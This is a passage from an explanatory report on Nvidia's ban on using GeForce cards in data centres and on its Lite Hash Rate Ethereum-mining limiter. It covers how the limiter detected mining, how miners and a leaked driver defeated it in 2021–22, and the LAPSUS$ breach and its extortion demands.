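Nvidia depended on hearing about breaches because no technical check backed up the clause. A driver can identify the cards in a machine, but not whether the machine is in an office or a data centre. The *NVIDIA Driver License Agreement* of February 2025 describes collecting configuration data, such as the type of GPU and processor, when someone installs the driver on Windows. It doesn't mention Linux, which most machine-learning servers run.

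Existing users could also keep an old driver. Lambda concluded in its post that any driver released before 30 November 2017 "should still be OK to use", but added that this wasn't legal advice. A Slashdot commenter said that most driver updates were for new games, so an older version would run a 1080 Ti just as well. The Launchpad user found the position less clear, because Ubuntu's package of driver 384.90 came without the clause but Nvidia's website displayed the new licence even for older versions. Two people with the same driver might therefore have accepted different terms, depending on where they got it.

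This loophole closed as the hardware aged. A driver from 2017 doesn't support cards released in 2018 or later, so anyone who wanted a newer GeForce card had to install a newer driver and accept its licence. The data-centre ban now appears in Linux packages too, including in the copyright file of Debian's package of driver 550.54.15. A seller can therefore make the licence for essential software stricter with each new generation of hardware, even if it can't change the terms for people who already have the old version.

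### Whether a court would uphold it

Some of the angriest Slashdot comments, written by lay readers, accused Nvidia of changing the terms on hardware that people had already bought. Lambda said it had spoken with its lawyers but didn't publish their opinion. The legal position may also vary by country. Nvidia's notice to Sakura relied on copyright in Japan, while the GeForce licence is subject to Delaware law and requires arbitration in California for most disputes.

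An American ruling about a computer game gives some idea of what Nvidia would have to prove. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California interpreted the licence for World of Warcraft, which, like Nvidia's, was subject to Delaware law. Blizzard had banned bots, programs that play the game automatically. The court held that players who used them broke their contract but didn't infringe Blizzard's copyright. A breach is also an infringement only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying.

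Nvidia's clause looks stronger than Blizzard's on both points. The words "not licensed for" read like a limit on scope, and installing a driver on a server makes a copy. This could matter a good deal because a company that shows infringement can ask a court to stop the copying, while a claim for breach of contract usually leads to compensation for the loss. A defendant could still argue that its machines weren't in a "datacenter", since Nvidia wrote the contract and left the word undefined. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in Japan, Germany or France, the home countries of Sakura, Hetzner and OVH.

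Hosts also have a reason not to challenge the clause. Under the GeForce licence, Nvidia may suspend a customer's rights to the driver while the customer is taking part in legal proceedings against it. A host that sued over the ban could therefore lose permission to use the driver its business depended on before any court had decided whether the ban was valid. Arbitration is also usually private, so a dispute could end without a public ruling for other hosts to rely on.

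### The licence in 2026

Nvidia has kept the ban and dropped the exception. The driver licence dated 25 February 2025 was still on Nvidia's website in June 2026. It covers the company's drivers generally, but has a separate paragraph for GeForce and Titan software. The table compares this licence with the older GeForce one.

| Subject | Older GeForce licence | Driver licence of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
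| Use in a data centre | Not licensed | Not licensed |
| Blockchain work in a data centre | Permitted | No exception |
| Commercial hosting | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cards covered | GeForce and Titan cards the customer owns | The same |
| Checks on compliance | None mentioned | Customer must supply "reasonably requested information" |
| Customer takes legal action against Nvidia | Nvidia may suspend or end the licence during the case | Licence ends automatically if the case concerns the software |

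The NVIDIA driver licence dated 27 February 2023 no longer included the exception for blockchain processing. Nvidia had spent part of 2021 and 2022 trying to slow Ethereum mining on GeForce cards, and Ethereum had stopped using miners in September 2022. Either could explain the change. The older GeForce licence was still online in July 2026 with the exception intact, apparently because Nvidia had not updated its website.

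The duty to supply information is the nearest thing in the licence to an audit, but Nvidia can use it only once it has identified someone to question. A host that advertises GeForce servers would find it hard to refuse a request, while a company that quietly runs the cards for its own purposes may never receive one.

The 2025 licence also serves public policy by requiring customers to agree to comply with export and sanctions laws, including restrictions on destinations, end users and end uses. This is weak evidence that Nvidia would volunteer for on-chip governance, because the law imposes those duties anyway and the requirement places almost no burden on Nvidia. The requirement is also no easier to enforce than the data-centre ban, since a smuggler can accept the terms and ignore them.

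### GeForce cards for rent

The ban didn't end GeForce hosting. In *GeForce Software Licence*, an undated thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone at a cloud-computing startup asked whether it was allowed to rent out GeForce cards for machine learning, and named two companies already offering GeForce servers, LeaderGPU and iRender. LeaderGPU's website reportedly listed GeForce RTX cards, which first came out in 2018, and described the company as a member of Inception, Nvidia's programme for startups.

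The reply on the forum was "We don't allow Geforce usage in DC (except Blockchain)." The "we" suggests that it came from an Nvidia employee, and the mention of blockchain suggests that the exchange took place before Nvidia removed the exception. The thread shows a business openly renting out the cards while apparently belonging to an Nvidia programme, but it doesn't show how common such hosting was then or is now.

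Nvidia may have given LeaderGPU permission, which its promise to deal with users "on a case-by-case basis" would have allowed. It may also have decided that a small host wasn't worth pursuing, or the people running Inception may never have checked. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, so a government relying on such a licence would need to know which exemptions the chipmaker had granted in order to distinguish permitted uses from breaches that nobody had acted on.

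## How the Lite Hash Rate limiter detected and slowed mining

Nvidia could enforce the data-centre clause only if someone told it about a breach. In February 2021 it tried a limit that did not rely on such reports. Software on the buyer's computer would detect Ethereum mining and slow the card. Nvidia had expressly allowed mining in its 2017 licence, but by 2021 miners were competing with gamers for scarce cards.

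### The shortage and the announcement

Ethereum miners earned new coins by trial and error. A miner's computer combined a summary of recent transactions with a guessed number, called a nonce, and computed a hash of the two. If the hash fell below a target, the miner won a reward. Nobody could tell in advance which guess would work, so a miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses per second. Hash rates for graphics cards are usually given in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

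*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021), published on the hardware site AnandTech, reported that a GeForce RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day from mining. At its list price of $1,500, the card would pay for itself in about 100 days. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, so few reached shops and prices rose.

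On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced on its blog that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 would "detect specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). It also announced a separate line of mining-only cards without display outputs. The RTX 3060 went on sale a week later at $329.

Nvidia didn't limit the cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress point out that it had little choice, since owners of those cards could mine with the drivers they already had. With a new card, Nvidia could put the limiter in every driver from the start, although laptops with a mobile RTX 3060 had been shipping since late January with unrestricted drivers that a hacker could study. Nvidia confirmed that its Linux drivers would have the limit too, which mattered because most dedicated miners probably used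 Linux.

### Why Ethereum mining is easy to recognise

Ethereum's mining algorithm, Ethash, makes a card spend most of its time fetching data from memory. Its designers wanted to prevent specialised chips from having a large advantage over ordinary hardware. A chip built for one calculation can do the arithmetic very efficiently, but it still has to wait for memory.

Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, which documents a version of the algorithm for that company's programmable chips, describes how it works. The miner first builds a large dataset and stores it in the card's memory. The dataset began at 1 GB and grows every 30,000 blocks, and by early 2021 it was over 4 GB, far too big for the small, fast cache on the chip. Each guess then goes through these steps:

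1. The card runs the transaction summary and the nonce through a hash function called Keccak. The result determines the first place to read in the dataset.
2. It reads 128 bytes from that place and mixes them into its running result.
3. The mixed result determines the next place to read, and the card repeats the process until it has made 64 reads.
4. It hashes the final mixture and compares the answer with the target.

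The card can't fetch the second piece of data until it has processed the first, because the result determines where the second is stored. A GPU compensates for the delay by working on thousands of guesses at once, so that others can use the memory while one waits for data. Once the memory is delivering data as fast as it can, the hash rate depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

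The maximum is easy to work out. Each hash needs 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 GB/s, so the card can compute at most

360,000,000,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 44 million hashes a second.

This fits the 40 to 45 MH/s reported by TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (2021). Some testers got nearly 50 MH/s, which would require about 410 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so they presumably raised the memory's clock speed, as miners often do.

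Two other cards in the RTX 3060's series show that arithmetic capacity has little effect on mining speed. The RTX 3070 has about a fifth more arithmetic cores than the RTX 3060 Ti, but both have 448 GB/s of memory bandwidth. In the figures that Smith and Cutress collected, the RTX 3070 mined at 62 MH/s and the RTX 3060 Ti at 60 MH/s.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, describes Ethash as limited by memory bandwidth and made up almost entirely of random reads, which makes it "rather easy to tell apart" from games and even from other computing work. Games tend to read neighbouring pieces of data, reuse much of what they read, and do a lot of arithmetic on it.

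Miners also couldn't change the pattern much. A program that skipped some of the reads or took them from different places would get the wrong hash, which the network would reject. In the comments under Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis argued that Nvidia was in effect putting an antivirus engine in its drivers, and that working out a program's purpose is much harder than noticing that a processor is running too fast. Another reader replied that a cryptocurrency can't adapt as easily as a virus. Changing its algorithm means getting the whole network to switch, and may split the currency in two.

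The reply seems right about Ethereum, but it depends on a feature that most computing lacks. Someone training a neural network can change the order of the work or the precision of the numbers and still get a useful model. The limiter is therefore evidence about workload detection (inferring what a chip is computing from its behaviour) in an unusually favourable case.

### What the limiter observed and what it slowed

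Nvidia never published the limiter's design. It said the driver looked for "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm, but didn't say which ones. There are two obvious ways to detect mining. The driver could check a program's code for similarities to an Ethereum miner before running it, or it could measure the card's behaviour while the program ran. The second method was practical because Nvidia's GPUs have counters that record activity such as memory traffic.

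The Chinese site Expreview tested a revised RTX 3060 in May 2021, and Shilov reported the results in *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti*. The revised card slowed down as soon as mining began, while the original RTX 3060 took some time to react. That delay makes sense if the driver was collecting measurements before deciding whether the card was mining. But Nvidia could also have added the delay on purpose, to make the limiter harder to study, and the revised card's immediate reaction fits either method of detection.

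It is also unclear how the limiter slowed the card. Smith and Cutress didn't know whether the driver would lower the clock speed or keep part of the chip from working on the job. Testers could measure only the result:

| Card | Ethereum speed without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, original | 40–45 MH/s | 20–25 MH/s |
| RTX 3060, revised | About 40 MH/s (original card) | 20–22 MH/s |
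| RTX 3070 Ti | About 80 MH/s | 40 MH/s |

By the same calculation as before, an RTX 3060 mining at 22 MH/s reads about 180 GB/s from memory. Whatever the limiter acted on, it left half of the card's memory bandwidth unused.

The limit seems to have reduced electricity use by much less than it reduced mining speed. Expreview's card drew 119 watts at 20 to 22 MH/s. An unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti drew about the same in Smith and Cutress's figures and mined nearly three times as fast. The comparison is rough, because the two cards differ and miners often tune theirs to save power. Still, if a limited card earns half as much and uses nearly as much electricity, its owner's profit falls by more than half.

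### Checks on the rest of the computer

Testers found two more checks when they tried driver 470.05, which Nvidia had released without the full limit. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Fool Nvidia's Anti-Mining Limiter With $6 HDMI Dummy Plug* reported that an RTX 3060 mined at full speed with this driver only if it had a monitor attached and at least eight PCIe lanes (the data channels between a card and the motherboard). The German site Hardwareluxx installed an RTX 3060 as the second card in a computer and found that the limit still applied. HotHardware's *Simple GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Crypto Limiter Bypass Discovered* reported that the card's speed fell from nearly 50 to 22 MH/s.

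These checks give the driver information about the computer around the card. A gamer normally puts one card in a full-width slot and connects it to a monitor. A miner wants as many cards as possible on one cheap motherboard, so they often connect each card through a single PCIe lane. One lane is enough because the dataset is stored in the card's own memory and the computer sends the card very little data during mining. Most of the cards in a mining rig have no monitor.

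Nvidia didn't explain the checks. It may have considered letting gamers mine on a single card while slowing mining farms, or the checks may have been left over from development. The reports concern one unfinished driver, so they don't show that ordinary drivers used the same signals. The signals were weak because miners could make a computer look like a gaming PC, and they soon did.

### The "secure handshake"

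Smith and Cutress saw a real chance that the limiter wouldn't work for very long, because it was in the driver. If one person made a driver without it, everybody with an RTX 3060 could use a copy. Nvidia answered that the limiter didn't rely on the driver alone. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that Nvidia first told the magazine that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", then narrowed this to say that end users couldn't remove the limiter from the driver, because of a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)". An Nvidia spokesman, Brian Del Rizzo, used almost the same words on Twitter on 19 February.

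The claim implied that an altered driver would be useless, because the card would detect the change and limit its mining speed. A miner would also have to replace the VBIOS. Tom's Hardware explained that this would be difficult because nobody outside Nvidia had been able to read, edit and reload a card's VBIOS since the RTX 20 generation. Enthusiasts could only swap in an unmodified VBIOS from another card. A miner would therefore need to write a new VBIOS from scratch or get a leaked one without the limit, and would still need a matching driver. The signature checks on the card's firmware would also hinder a home-made version.

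Nvidia's revised statement covers removal of the limit by "end users", but not by Nvidia itself. Nvidia's driver 470.05 restored full speed on the original RTX 3060 without any change to the card's firmware, so the driver alone could turn off the limit on those cards. The handshake may have protected the driver from tampering, but it can't have enforced the limit independently of the driver.

The statement also covers only removing the limiter, but a miner might instead leave it in place and evade detection. Tom's Hardware suggested that a clever programmer could find a way to mine without the card detecting it. Tallis had made a similar point in his comments, writing that the hard part for Nvidia wasn't making a secure lock but "figuring out when it's supposed to unlocked or locked".

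### New cards, new identities

Nvidia couldn't withdraw driver 470.05 from people who had already downloaded it, so it changed the cards it was about to make. In April 2021, AleksandarK's *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU* relayed a report from the Hong Kong site HKEPC that a chip labelled GA106-302 would replace the GA106-300 in the RTX 3060. HEXUS added that the new cards would have the PCI device ID 2504. A driver uses this number, which the card reports to the computer, to decide whether it supports the card. Notebookcheck, citing a test by Expreview, confirmed that older drivers didn't recognise the new ID.

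NVIDIA's *Metro Exodus Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver* announced that driver 466.27 updated the limiter and was required for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) explains that 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia works on several numbered branches at once. A card that only refused drivers numbered below 466.27 would have accepted 470.05. The new device ID solves this problem, because 470.05 came out before the new cards and didn't list them.

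On 18 May Nvidia extended the limit to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said that Nvidia would label newly made cards "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box and in shop listings, because it had first sold these models at full mining speed. Smith thought Nvidia probably had to label them for legal reasons too, since it was selling a more restricted product under the same name. Nvidia did not relabel the RTX 3060, because that card had been limited since launch.

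Smith also reported that the labelled cards had a new VBIOS that required driver 466.71 or later. The card's firmware rejected old drivers, which is the reverse of rollback protection, in which a chip rejects old firmware. This is stronger than a new device ID, because someone who altered an old driver to accept the new ID would still have to pass the VBIOS check. Nvidia didn't explain how the VBIOS checked the driver.

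| Cards | On sale | Minimum driver reported |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, original | February 2021 | None beyond the launch driver |
| RTX 3060, revised | Mid-May 2021 | 466.27 |
| RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti with the LHR label | Late May 2021 | 466.71 |
| RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti | June 2021 | Not reported |
| RTX 3050 8GB and RTX 3080 12GB | January 2022 | Not reported |

The last two cards had what the press called version 3 of the limiter. By then miners had recovered much of the lost speed on the earlier cards, but version 3 at first held these two to about 50% of full mining speed again, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

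Nvidia never released a mining-limited version of the RTX 3090, its fastest gaming card of early 2021. Smith attributed this to the card's high price, which gave miners a poorer return than the RTX 3080 or 3060 Ti, so fewer of them wanted it.

### Coins that escaped

The limiter missed some mining because Nvidia had designed it around one algorithm. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3070 Ti Crypto Mining* found that the card's speed halved as soon as it started mining Ethereum, but that it mined Ravencoin and Conflux at full speed. The site also estimated the card's daily earnings at June 2021 prices. The payback times below assume that a miner could buy the card at its list price of $599, which was nearly impossible at the time.

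| Use of an RTX 3070 Ti | Profit per day | Days to recover $599 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, if there were no limit | $4.50 | 133 |
| Best other coin | $3.25 | 184 |
| Ethereum with the limit | $2.25 | 266 |

The limiter halved the profit from mining Ethereum, but a miner who switched to another coin lost only about 28%. The loss would have been larger if many miners had switched, because each coin pays out a roughly fixed amount each day, which its miners share in proportion to their hash rates. Switching to the smaller coins could therefore help only some of Ethereum's miners.

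One of these gaps led to false reports that miners had cracked the limiter. In March 2021, TechRadar and other outlets made the claim after a screenshot appeared to show a Chinese modification running an RTX 3060 at 45 MH/s in Ethereum. TechRadar's article also noted that the card seemed to be running Octopus, the algorithm for Conflux, which Nvidia hadn't tried to limit. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) rejected the story two days after the screenshot appeared. A card mining at full speed didn't prove that anyone had broken the limiter, since it might have been running an algorithm that Nvidia hadn't limited.

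### Other work that the limiter caught

The limiter also slowed coins that Nvidia hadn't mentioned. Guru3D's *RTX 3080 Ti mining limiter also affects other cryptocurrencies* reported that these included Ethereum Classic and Ergo. The effect on Ethereum Classic is unsurprising, because it continues an older version of Ethereum and uses almost the same algorithm. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* later confirmed this effect by mining Ethereum Classic on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 75 MH/s with a driver that had the limiter and 103 MH/s with one that didn't. The reduction was less than 50%, probably because mining programs could by then avoid part of the limit.

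Ergo is more informative because its algorithm uses a different hash function from Ethash but also makes many random reads from a large table. A detector that only checked for Keccak or for known Ethereum programs would have missed it. Unless Nvidia had deliberately added Ergo as a second target, its detector was probably responding to the pattern of memory use. Ravencoin and Conflux also read from large datasets, but they do more arithmetic between reads, which may be why the limiter did not slow them.

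The RTX 3080 Ti figures for these coins came from a leaker on Twitter, and the press reported them inconsistently. Guru3D gave about 52 MH/s for Ravencoin and called the coin unrestricted, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Ti Nerfs Not Only Ethereum Hash Rate* gave 23 MH/s. Tom's Hardware's own test of the RTX 3070 Ti supports Guru3D's version.

The limiter's effect on Ergo mining did Nvidia no harm, since the company wanted to discourage miners anyway. Slowing a game or a scientific program would have been a more serious mistake, but there is no good evidence that this happened. Nvidia said the LHR cards performed the same as the originals in games and in computing other than Ethereum mining. Expreview found no difference in games, and Smith wrote in May 2021 that AnandTech hadn't seen the limiter react to anything else on the RTX 3060.

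Those tests are reassuring about games, but they cover only a small part of what people can run on a GPU. The programs most at risk would be those that read randomly from a large table, such as some database searches and physics simulations. Tallis expected few complaints even if the detector wrongly flagged some programs, because relatively few people used GeForce cards for general computing. Anyone affected might not have recognised the problem, because Nvidia hadn't published the rule that triggered the limiter and they would have needed an unrestricted card to compare speeds.

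## How the mining limiter was defeated, 2021 to 2022

By the end of May 2022, miners could mine Ethereum at or near full speed on almost every card that had the limiter. Nvidia had signed a driver without the full limit in March 2021. Programmers then wrote mining software that ran on Nvidia's ordinary drivers and avoided the limiter, partly at first and then completely. As far as is publicly known, nobody forged an Nvidia signature to defeat the limiter.

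The press counted three versions of the limiter: version 1 on the original RTX 3060, version 2 on the cards released between mid-May and June 2021, and version 3 on the two cards from January 2022.

### A valid signature on the wrong driver

In early March 2021 the limiter still looked secure. After a misread screenshot led to reports of a Chinese crack, The Block asked Chinese miners and operators of mining pools (services that combine many miners' work and share out the rewards) about it, and none had seen a working bypass. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told the site that a bypass would require one of Nvidia's private keys to sign an altered driver and VBIOS. She thought only an Nvidia employee could do it.

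Nvidia accidentally defeated the limiter itself that same week, when it released driver 470.05 to developers and people who test early versions of Windows. The German sites Hardwareluxx and ComputerBase discovered that the driver lacked the complete limiter (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). It raised the RTX 3060's mining speed from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed it from its website.

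Taking the driver down achieved little, because Notebookcheck quickly found several copies elsewhere online. The copies still worked, since the card only needed a genuine Nvidia signature. The driver also had no expiry date, so Smith expected Windows miners to be able to use it indefinitely. To recall it, Nvidia would have had to make cards it had already sold reject a driver they used to accept. New firmware might have done that, but miners had no reason to install it. Nvidia could block the driver only on cards it hadn't yet made, which it did in May with the new device ID.

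Minehan was therefore right that a driver without the limit would need Nvidia's signature to run. Tom's Hardware mentioned in *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* that some miners seemed to need a hacked VBIOS as well, but the site's own card ran at full speed without one.

The mistake was valuable to someone with a single card. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 could make a profit of about $5 a day, enough to cover its $329 list price in 66 days. Mining farms gained less because the driver was for Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux. The driver also still slowed second cards and cards without a monitor or enough PCIe lanes.

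Suppose a miner had six RTX 3060s in one computer and only the first escaped the limit. The total hash rate would rise from 6 × 25 = 150 MH/s to 45 + 5 × 25 = 170 MH/s, a gain of 13%, whereas the owner of a single card would gain 80%. A $6 plug could imitate a monitor, but the other five cards would still lack the PCIe lanes needed to escape the limit.

### Mining below the threshold

No one made much progress against version 2 for about eleven weeks. On 15 August 2021 the developers of NBMiner, a popular mining program, released an update that they said restored limited cards to 70% of full speed. NiceHash, which makes competing software, announced a 70% bypass the same month, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Nicehash*.

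2Miners, a mining pool, tested successive releases of NBMiner on the RTX 3080 Ti. The card mined Ethereum at 116 MH/s without the limit and 64 MH/s with it. The last column below shows the share of the missing 52 MH/s that each release recovered.

| NBMiner release | Measured speed | Share of full speed | Share of lost speed recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 64 MH/s | 55% | None |
| 15 August 2021 | 77–78 MH/s | 67% | About 26% |
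| 24 November 2021 | 83–85 MH/s | 72% | About 38% |
| 8 May 2022 | 115–119 MH/s | 100% | All |

The 70% figure therefore exaggerates the early success, because these cards already ran at 55% with the limiter fully working. Six months after release, version 2 still blocked more than half of the mining performance it had originally blocked.

The August and November releases probably worked by keeping the card's activity just below the level that triggered the limiter. At 8,192 bytes per hash, a card mining at 77.5 MH/s reads about 635 GB/s from memory, compared with 950 GB/s at 116 MH/s. If the limiter monitored memory traffic, it apparently allowed the lower rate but not the higher one. Once triggered, it cut the card to 64 MH/s, or about 524 GB/s. A miner who held the card at 77.5 MH/s could therefore mine faster than one who ran it at full speed and triggered the limiter.

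2Miners' measurements fit this explanation. The load on the card and its memory stayed steady during the tests, as it would if the program were holding back evenly. If the program had instead run at full speed until the limiter took effect and then restarted, the load should have risen and fallen repeatedly. NBMiner also had a log message for an "LHR lock", so it evidently checked whether the limiter had been triggered. None of this required changing the driver or the card's firmware, so the signature checks had nothing to detect.

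Nvidia could have lowered the threshold, but that would have increased the risk of slowing other programs by mistake. Miners could also have avoided a tighter limit in a new driver by keeping the old one, so new products were the only ones on which Nvidia could be sure of tightening the limit, as it did with version 3.

### Two coins on one card

Mining Ethereum at reduced speed left part of the card idle. T-Rex, another mining program, used the remaining 30% or so to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Ethereum mining remained slower, but the card's owner recovered most of the lost income.

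The June 2021 estimates for an RTX 3070 Ti, $4.50 a day from unrestricted Ethereum mining and $3.25 from the best other coin, give a rough idea of how much. If the card's capacity divided neatly, a 70/30 split would earn

0.7 × $4.50 + 0.3 × $3.25 ≈ $4.13,

or 92% of the unrestricted income. Real cards probably did somewhat worse, since the two jobs compete for the same memory and electricity. Ethereum at 70% speed with nothing else would have earned $3.15, slightly less than switching to the other coin altogether.

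The limiter was meant to make GeForce cards unattractive to miners, so miners' income matters more than hash rate. By that measure, splitting the card weakened the limiter more than the 2021 NBMiner releases did on their own.

### The unlocker that was malware

In February 2022 a program called "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker" appeared on GitHub. Its author, known only as Sergey, promised full Ethereum mining speed on any RTX 30 card. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke*, the program was supposed to write a modified VBIOS to the card and pair it with custom drivers from a private server.

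PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware reported favourably on the program at first, as Stuff (2022) pointed out. Then, on 23 February, the hardware journalist Hassan Mujtaba warned people not to download it. The program did not change the hash rate but infected PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, according to TechSpot's *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware*.

The claim should have looked doubtful from the start, because loading an edited VBIOS would have required Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the signature checks. As with the false Chinese crack, news sites reported that the limiter had been defeated before anyone had measured an Ethereum hash rate. Press reports of a bypass are therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested the bypass.

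### The LAPSUS$ breach

On the day of Mujtaba's warning, Nvidia discovered that someone had broken into its network. It confirmed on 1 March that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking them online, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). Nvidia had found no ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and expected no disruption to its business.

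A group called LAPSUS$ claimed responsibility. It had 8 to 10 known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, a US government body, studied the group's attacks in general. It found that some members were juveniles and that the group relied heavily on tricking employees and using stolen passwords. It received no evidence that a government was behind the group.

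LAPSUS$ said that it had taken about 1 TB of data from Nvidia. When Security Affairs covered the breach, the group had leaked only around 20 GB, including what it said were credentials for all of Nvidia's employees. According to Vumetric's *Hackers to NVIDIA* (2022), the group described its first big release as containing source code from the graphics driver, including "Falcon, LHR, and such". If that was accurate, outsiders could now read code for both the mining limiter and the Falcon control processors, which help protect the card's firmware. The group also claimed that Nvidia had hacked it back and encrypted its copy of the data.

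LAPSUS$ demanded that Nvidia update the firmware of every RTX 30 card to remove the limiter, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if it didn't. In the message, which Sophos reproduced, the group presented the demand as help for the "mining and gaming community", but did not explain how gamers would benefit from a change that made their cards more attractive to miners.

At the same time, the group was trying to sell its own bypass. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reported on 28 February that the bypass was supposed to defeat version 2 of the limiter on chips from the GA104 to the GA102, a range that covers cards from the RTX 3060 Ti upwards. According to Digital Trends, LAPSUS$ also advertised that buyers wouldn't have to rewrite the card's firmware, which the group said meant "big money for any miner developer".

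The two plans conflicted, because nobody would have had a reason to buy the bypass if Nvidia had given in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* found the demand odd for that reason. The group may have been bluffing about the bypass, or may have cared more about attention than money. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that researchers disagreed about the group's motives, and that their suggestions included profit, notoriety, amusement and ideology.

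LAPSUS$ then also demanded that Nvidia make its current and future drivers open source by Friday 4 March, or the group would release the design files for Nvidia's chips, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* (2022). Nvidia didn't lift the mining limit in response, and the limit was still slowing cards two months later. The police eventually caught several people connected with this group and similar ones. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* concluded that LAPSUS$ apparently never got the chance to publish its bypass. It isn't known whether the group sold a copy privately.

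### What the stolen certificates could sign

The stolen data included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which let Windows check who published a program. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported that criminals soon used them to sign malware. To do this, the criminals must also have had the matching private keys.

VeriSign had issued both certificates, which expired in September 2014 and July 2018, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022). A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explained that Windows would still install a driver signed with them until Microsoft added them to its list of revoked certificates.

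The stolen certificates are different from the keys that sign GPU firmware. Windows uses VeriSign certificates to verify programs, while the GPU checks its own firmware without Windows. Someone with the certificates might have got Windows to load an altered driver, but couldn't have used them to make the boot ROM accept altered firmware. The certificates probably wouldn't have satisfied the "secure handshake" either, because the limiter also worked on Linux, which doesn't rely on Windows certificates.

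There is no good public evidence that LAPSUS$ obtained the firmware keys. With them, it could have signed a VBIOS without the limiter, and Nvidia could not easily have stopped existing cards from accepting it. The group emphasized that its bypass left the firmware unchanged, which is consistent with being unable to sign firmware, though this would have been a selling point in any case.

### Full speed in May 2022

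In a Twitter post quoted by The Cryptonomist, NiceHash announced on 7 May 2022 that it had fully unlocked the limiter. The bypass was part of its QuickMiner program, which ran only on Windows and supported only Ethereum's mining algorithm. The next day, NBMiner's developers released a full bypass for both Windows and Linux.

After the false alarms, several people tested the claims. Tom's Hardware raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 MH/s to 108 to 110 MH/s, and stopped there because the card's memory had reached 108 °C. The Polish site Benchmark.pl got 117 MH/s from the same model, which had previously run at 85 to 88 MH/s. The starting speeds in both tests were well above 64 MH/s, so they probably already included a partial bypass. PC Gamer noted that a couple of people with a limited RTX 3060 had seen no improvement.

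2Miners made the most careful check of NBMiner, although as a pool it had an interest in encouraging people to mine. A program can display whatever hash rate its developer likes, so 2Miners' count of "shares" is more convincing. Shares are partial solutions that a miner sends to the pool as proof of work, and each one took 8,726 million guesses on average. One computer with two RTX 3080 Ti cards sent 2,174 shares in 22.35 hours (80,460 seconds), so its speed was

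2,174 × 8,726 million ÷ 80,460 ≈ 236 million guesses a second,

or 118 MH/s per card. With that many shares, luck would typically move the result by only about 2%. The other two computers gave 118 and 112 MH/s per card, so the limiter had stopped having any clear effect.

Version 3 still worked at this point. When Tom's Hardware tried QuickMiner on an RTX 3080 12GB, the card stayed at around 65 MH/s. Later in May, NiceHash released an update. According to NiceHash figures reported by Tom's Hardware, it brought well-tuned version 3 cards to 90% of full speed, about 104 MH/s on the RTX 3080 12GB and 30 MH/s on the RTX 3050. A reader commented under the article that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier.

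The full bypass came too late to earn miners much. Graphics card prices had been falling since at least the start of the year, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, and Tom's Hardware put the profit from an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day. At that rate, a miner who bought the card when NiceHash announced the bypass would have earned roughly $460 by mid-September, when Ethereum stopped using miners. Recovering the card's price would have taken nearly a year.

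### Whether the theft led to the bypass

Nobody has publicly established that NiceHash or NBMiner used material stolen from Nvidia. Both had partly bypassed the limiter in 2021, long before the breach, so their developers already understood a good deal about it.

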